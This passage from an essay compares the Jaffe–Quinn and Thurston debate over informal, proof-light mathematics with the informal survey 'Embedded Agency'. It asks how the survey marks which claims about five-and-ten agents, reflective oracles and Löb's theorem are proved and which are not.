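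Mathematicians have argued about a related question, whether informal mathematics harms the field that produces it. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn divide mathematical work into two stages. In the first, which they call "theoretical", mathematicians develop intuitions, make conjectures and outline possible justifications. In the second, mathematicians correct these and make them reliable by proof. Jaffe and Quinn compare proof to experiment in the natural sciences, because both show theorists which ideas are wrong.

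They have no objection to open speculation, and credit famous conjectures with inspiring whole fields. Their complaint is about speculation presented as an established result. They describe four kinds of damage:

- Speculation goes astray without the corrections that proof provides.
- Other researchers don't know which parts they can rely on.
- If someone has already claimed full credit for a theorem, nobody else has much reason to do the work of proving it, and the area dies.
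- Students imitate the speculation without first acquiring the disciplined background it needs.

One of their examples involved Jaffe himself. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory. Two years later no proof had appeared, so James Glimm, Jaffe and Thomas Spencer resumed their own work on the problem and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement. Another example was William Thurston's theorem about the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces. According to Jaffe and Quinn, he never fully published the proof, and for many researchers the claim became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

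As a remedy, they proposed that authors write "conjecture" where they have no theorem and "supporting argument" where they have no proof, and ideally put a warning in the title and abstract. They also proposed that a major share of the credit go to whoever supplies the proof.

Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), replied that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of this. Understanding is easiest to convey in conversation. Two specialists in the same subfield can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, with gestures and sketches. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk, and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages.

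Thurston's main evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved important theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the main ones in the conventional style. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject. He thought this was because newcomers found his papers too hard to get into and his rapid succession of theorems left them little credit to earn, not because the questions had run out. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on teaching his way of thinking and was slow to publish proofs. He sent informal notes to about 1,200 people, and many ran seminars on them. Some reported spending three weeks on the details of a single section. By his account, the field was still thriving in 1994.

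Jaffe and Quinn blame the death of a field on claims without proofs, while Thurston saw a field decline after he had published his proofs. But his evidence is two episodes from his own life, and he was defending himself. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this context. He was also not arguing for lower standards. He wrote that careful proofs were very important, that he had checked his own at length, and that he had explained the details to those who were ready for them.

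### A field whose main survey is informal

*Embedded Agency* as a whole does well by Jaffe and Quinn's standard, because Demski and Garrabrant call it an informal survey. Its individual claims do less well. The claim about the first five-and-ten agent has a proof behind it and the similar claim about a slow universe has none, but Demski and Garrabrant state both without qualification, and readers can't learn from a general warning which one is proved. Using Slepnev's "may" for the second claim would have met Jaffe and Quinn's demand without making the explanation harder to follow.

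Labels work only if people know what has been proved. Demski and Garrabrant based their claim about reflective oracles and the grain of truth problem on a peer-reviewed paper whose solution later turned out to be incomplete. In this case, the uncertainty Jaffe and Quinn feared came from the formal literature and carried over into the informal survey.

It is also unclear whether Jaffe and Quinn's norms should apply to all work on embedded agency. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, they explain that they were addressing mathematicians, and physicists who want their work considered as mathematics. Much of the work on embedded agency is an attempt to find the right concepts, and Jaffe and Quinn expect speculation at that stage. The logical results about Löb's theorem and proof search are mathematics, and a survey that covers both kinds of work has to make the difference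 clear to readers.

Thurston's argument supports the illustrated series in another way. Alexei and Emmy convey a way of thinking that is hard to extract from the technical reports, much as Thurston's notes did for geometry. The comment threads sometimes worked like his seminars, as when Rischel found the failing step in the mirror-image argument. Demski's drawn proof about Bayesian oscillation went further by giving readers a complete argument to examine.

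But Thurston's account depends on personal contact. As a student he distrusted results that people accepted without a written proof, until he found that he could ask and somebody would explain the proof or direct him to a person who could. He thought that communication worked well within a subfield and badly outside it, where familiar shorthand can mislead. Researchers who can ask Demski or Garrabrant have this kind of contact. Someone who has only the drawings can ask on a forum, but that doesn't always help. In the thread about the first line of the five-and-ten argument, for example, the discussion never got to Critch's theorem.
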